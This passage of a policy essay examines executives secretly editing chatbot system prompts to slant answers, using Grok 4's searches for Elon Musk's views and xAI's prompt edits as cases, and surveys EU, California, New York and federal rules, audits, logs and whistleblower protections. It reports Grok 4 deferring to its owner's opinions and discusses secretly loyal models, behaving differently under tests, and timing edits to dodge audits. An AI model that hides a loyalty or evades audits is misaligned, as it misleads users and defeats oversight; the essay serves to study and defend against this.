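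Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives are a distinct insider risk, partly because they can present unusual access as a business need. They predict that executives will be more tempted to tamper with models if one company suddenly develops far more capable ones, since a chief executive could use a secretly loyal model to shape policy and public debate. Their precedents are Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which did not involve chatbots. Volkswagen's is the closest parallel, because software in its cars behaved differently during official tests.

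A rogue engineer can act alone, but few executives edit production prompts themselves, so at least one other person usually knows about an executive's request.

### The owner's right to set an editorial line

One view is that a chatbot's owner may set its editorial policy, just as newspaper owners choose editors and decide which candidates to endorse without anyone calling it sabotage. On this view, someone has to decide how the chatbot handles disputed subjects, and a rule against any slant would require someone to judge what is neutral. Banerjee and Aarne accept part of this argument. They point out that news networks and social media companies already enforce particular positions through editorial policies and content moderation, which makes it harder to distinguish editorial standards from enforced loyalty.

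The comparison with newspapers is weaker on visibility. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same editorial, and rivals can quote it. A chatbot user gets a private answer and may take it as neutral, especially if the company advertises neutrality, as xAI does for Grok.

A narrower standard avoids most of this dispute by requiring the company to disclose the change, whoever orders it. The owner could still have the chatbot favor one party's tax plan, but users would be able to find out. Similarly, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company documents openly, but not with those it conceals.

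A useful disclosure would have to include the exact text, the times it was live and the share of users who received it. A company with good reason to keep the text secret could publish a cryptographic commitment to it and show the text to an auditor. Recording every version is safer than limiting the duty to "important" changes, because the executive who ordered an edit could also decide that it was unimportant.

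This standard doesn't satisfy people who object to political slant, because they will still have a slanted chatbot, or owners, who lose the ability to experiment quietly. A company can also comply in a way few people notice, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards. And a rule about changes doesn't cover behavior that nobody ordered, as may have happened with Grok 4.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

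xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. The visible record of the model's reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel."

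MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with first documenting that Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views when answering questions on sensitive topics. In one answer about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, 54 of 64 citations concerned Musk's views. TechCrunch found similar searches on other controversial subjects. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 did not refer to Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

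The behavior was inconsistent. Another user who asked Willison's question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine." When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support," the model ran five searches and gave a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides.

Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions, both of which Grok reproduced on request. The system prompt told the model to look for sources representing all sides. His best guess was that Grok checked Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought the behavior was probably unintended.

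xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The company added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder reports that the updated prompt called the old behavior undesirable and said that a fix to the model itself was on the way.

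Several people reproduced the searches and xAI acknowledged them, but their cause is less certain. Willison relied partly on Grok's own copy of its instructions, and xAI had an interest in calling the behavior an accident. Outsiders couldn't examine the training data to see whether it rewarded agreement with Musk. If xAI's account is right, nobody made an unauthorized change, so a check for one would have found nothing. Users noticed the behavior mainly because the app displayed the searches. If it had shown only the answer "Israel," they would have had little reason to suspect that Musk's posts had influenced it.

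### Prompt edits that followed Musk's complaints

People at xAI clearly wrote the mid-2025 edits to Grok's published prompts, and The New York Times tested their effect. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had published at different times. Comparing the answers showed how much the prompts alone could shift them.

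With the prompts in use by July 11, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social subjects such as abortion. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the same analysis found answers on social issues had moved further left. Either way, xAI's edits did not push every answer in the same direction, so the direction of an answer is poor evidence of what anyone ordered. The test would also have missed changes to the weights, the search results or any text that xAI had left out of the published prompts.

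Some edits came soon after Musk complained publicly. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes one case, in which Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. The table separates observations from possible inferences.

| Subject | Documented | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest threat to Western civilization | Musk said he would "fix that by morning," and the answer changed to low fertility rates | Whether Musk told staff what to write |
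| Political violence | Musk accused Grok in June of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix; the July prompt permitted "politically incorrect" claims, and with it Grok linked the left to more violent incidents | Whether the complaint led to that line |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Several users reproduced them, and xAI acknowledged them | Whether anyone trained the model to do this |

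The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public Grok's slant. That is a fair reading of the published prompts, but it does not identify who made the choices. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. Staff could have read his posts and edited the prompt without waiting for an order. In that case, an investigator who looked only for a written order from the owner would find nothing, even though the owner's wishes had determined the edit.

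xAI did fairly well by the disclosure standard with the July lines, because it published them, which let reporters test them. The May 2025 edit fails the standard because xAI never released the inserted text.

### Whether a quiet prompt edit triggers a legal duty

Four sets of rules come closest to covering edits ordered by senior leadership. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI and has a safety chapter for the most capable models. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright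 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that US federal agencies buy.

| Rules | Insider threats | System prompts | Incident reports | A quiet Edit A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Include senior management, but most measures protect weights and training | The company gives its prompt to the EU's AI Office | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Might require an updated report on the model |
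| California | Companies must publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders | No duty to disclose | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Almost certainly no duty |
| New York | Broadly follows California | Broadly follows California | Within 72 hours | Probably no duty |
| Federal order | Not covered | Vendors may disclose prompts to show compliance | Not covered | Might breach a contract |

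The European code is the only one of the four that names senior management as a possible insider threat. It also asks companies to separate duties at the top by having an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development. But its specific measures against insiders are staff training, isolation of models, checks for tampering with training data, and background checks on people who could access unreleased weights. None of these would require a second person to approve a prompt edit.

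Companies that sign the code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks, including its system prompt, by the time the model goes on the market. They must update the report if they have reason to think their case for accepting those risks no longer holds, for example because the model's tendencies have materially changed. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also submit a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

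The code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion, deception or personalized messages to strategically distort the beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A secret instruction to promote one political party in every conversation might therefore require an update to the report, though one sentence about tax plans probably would not. The company is the first to judge whether an update is required. Even if the AI Office received the new prompt, the public might see only a summary of the report that omits it.

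California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification by internal or external parties, but it never mentions system prompts. Unauthorized modification of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Edit C could go unreported if it merely slanted political answers. Edits A, B and D don't touch the weights, so they would count only if they led to something much worse, such as a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.

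New York's reporting deadline is much shorter, but it applies only if the edit is a reportable incident. In November 2026 the state opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, so it may clarify whether prompt edits are reportable.

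The federal order comes closest to the disclosure standard. It directs vendors not to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It also directed the White House budget office to let vendors show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. An agency that discovered Edit A could argue that the vendor had broken the contract. But the order does not itself require vendors to announce each later edit, and it does nothing for ordinary users. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that government assessments of bias can easily become political.

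### What companies have promised

Companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they manage severe risks, mostly deal with catastrophic misuse and the theft of model weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave final decisions on releases to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose, but allowed the board to reverse them. Anthropic's 2025 framework let staff report violations anonymously and provided a route to the board if a complaint concerned the officer in charge of the policy. Google DeepMind's security levels focused on preventing outsiders and insiders from stealing the weights. None of these provisions deals with an executive who wants to change a system prompt. xAI made its most specific promises about prompts after the May 2025 edit.

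California's law can make such promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. A company could therefore bind its executives to some extent by writing prompt logging into its framework. The state may not be able to enforce a promise about political slant, because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

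### Checks that leadership does not control

A public log with outside witnesses records an executive's edit like anyone else's, and the executive can't delete the entry unnoticed. The executive might order engineers to stop the servers from requiring log entries, but users' devices could detect that change if they check the servers' software through attestation. The New York Times's analysis shows that a public record can be useful even without witnesses, since reporters could rerun prompts that xAI had already replaced. The same analysis would be harder for early 2026, when xAI was not updating its prompt repository.

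Auditors can check the published record against the settings actually in use if they can read those settings directly from the live servers, and they should not rely on copies that staff prepare for them. In June 2026 members of Congress proposed a bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. As of September Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits from the RAISE Act before it became final.

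Auditors who visited twice a year and examined only the current settings would catch few temporary edits. If the visits were six months apart, an edit that lasted three weeks would have about an 11% chance of being live during one of them. An executive who knew the dates could avoid detection by making the edit between visits. Auditors therefore need the complete log of changes since their last visit.

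Outside auditors also need protection from the person whose decisions they examine. The European code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. An auditor whose contract the chief executive can cancel is in much the same position as a reviewer the chief executive can dismiss, so a board committee or a regulator should appoint the auditor. The code requires outside evaluators for many models and says they should receive the system prompt where appropriate. But their job is to assess a model's risks, so they might never see a later edit to the live service.

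Customers' own tests can detect a change whether an intern or the owner ordered it, because they depend only on the model's answers. However, customers have to test the right product. The Decoder reports that a version of Grok for businesses, which ran without the editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same 41 questions. A company that tested only that version would have found little sign of the slant in Grok's answers on X. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another. This could help detect edits ordered by an executive because no single chief executive controls all the developers, though their models may also disagree for innocent reasons.

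### Whistleblowers

An employee who typed or approved the sentence may be the only person outside senior management who knows why it is there. California's new protections for employees who report problems at AI developers cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their reports must also concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A product engineer whom the chief executive told to praise one party's tax plan would probably meet neither condition. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a slanted prompt may be legal.

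For employees who do qualify, the law provides for reports that accuse senior leaders. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but this requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

Protection is weaker elsewhere. MultiState reports that New York's final law omits the whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts. The European code lists a policy against retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

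A lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 illustrates what employees may fear. Devin Kim, a former engineer on xAI's post-training team, alleges that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim says he lost his job shortly before he was due to present safety findings to the company's leadership in September 2025. The complaint mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who has since left, and not Musk. It accuses Ba of opposing safety measures and retaliating against employees who wanted stronger ones. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, had not publicly responded when the article appeared.

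As Mullick describes them, these allegations concern weak safeguards, not a secret edit to the prompt. But an engineer who refused to make such an edit would depend on the same protections. A company could reduce that dependence by automatically sending every refused or waived review to a board committee, so the engineer would not have to decide whether to report the chief executive.
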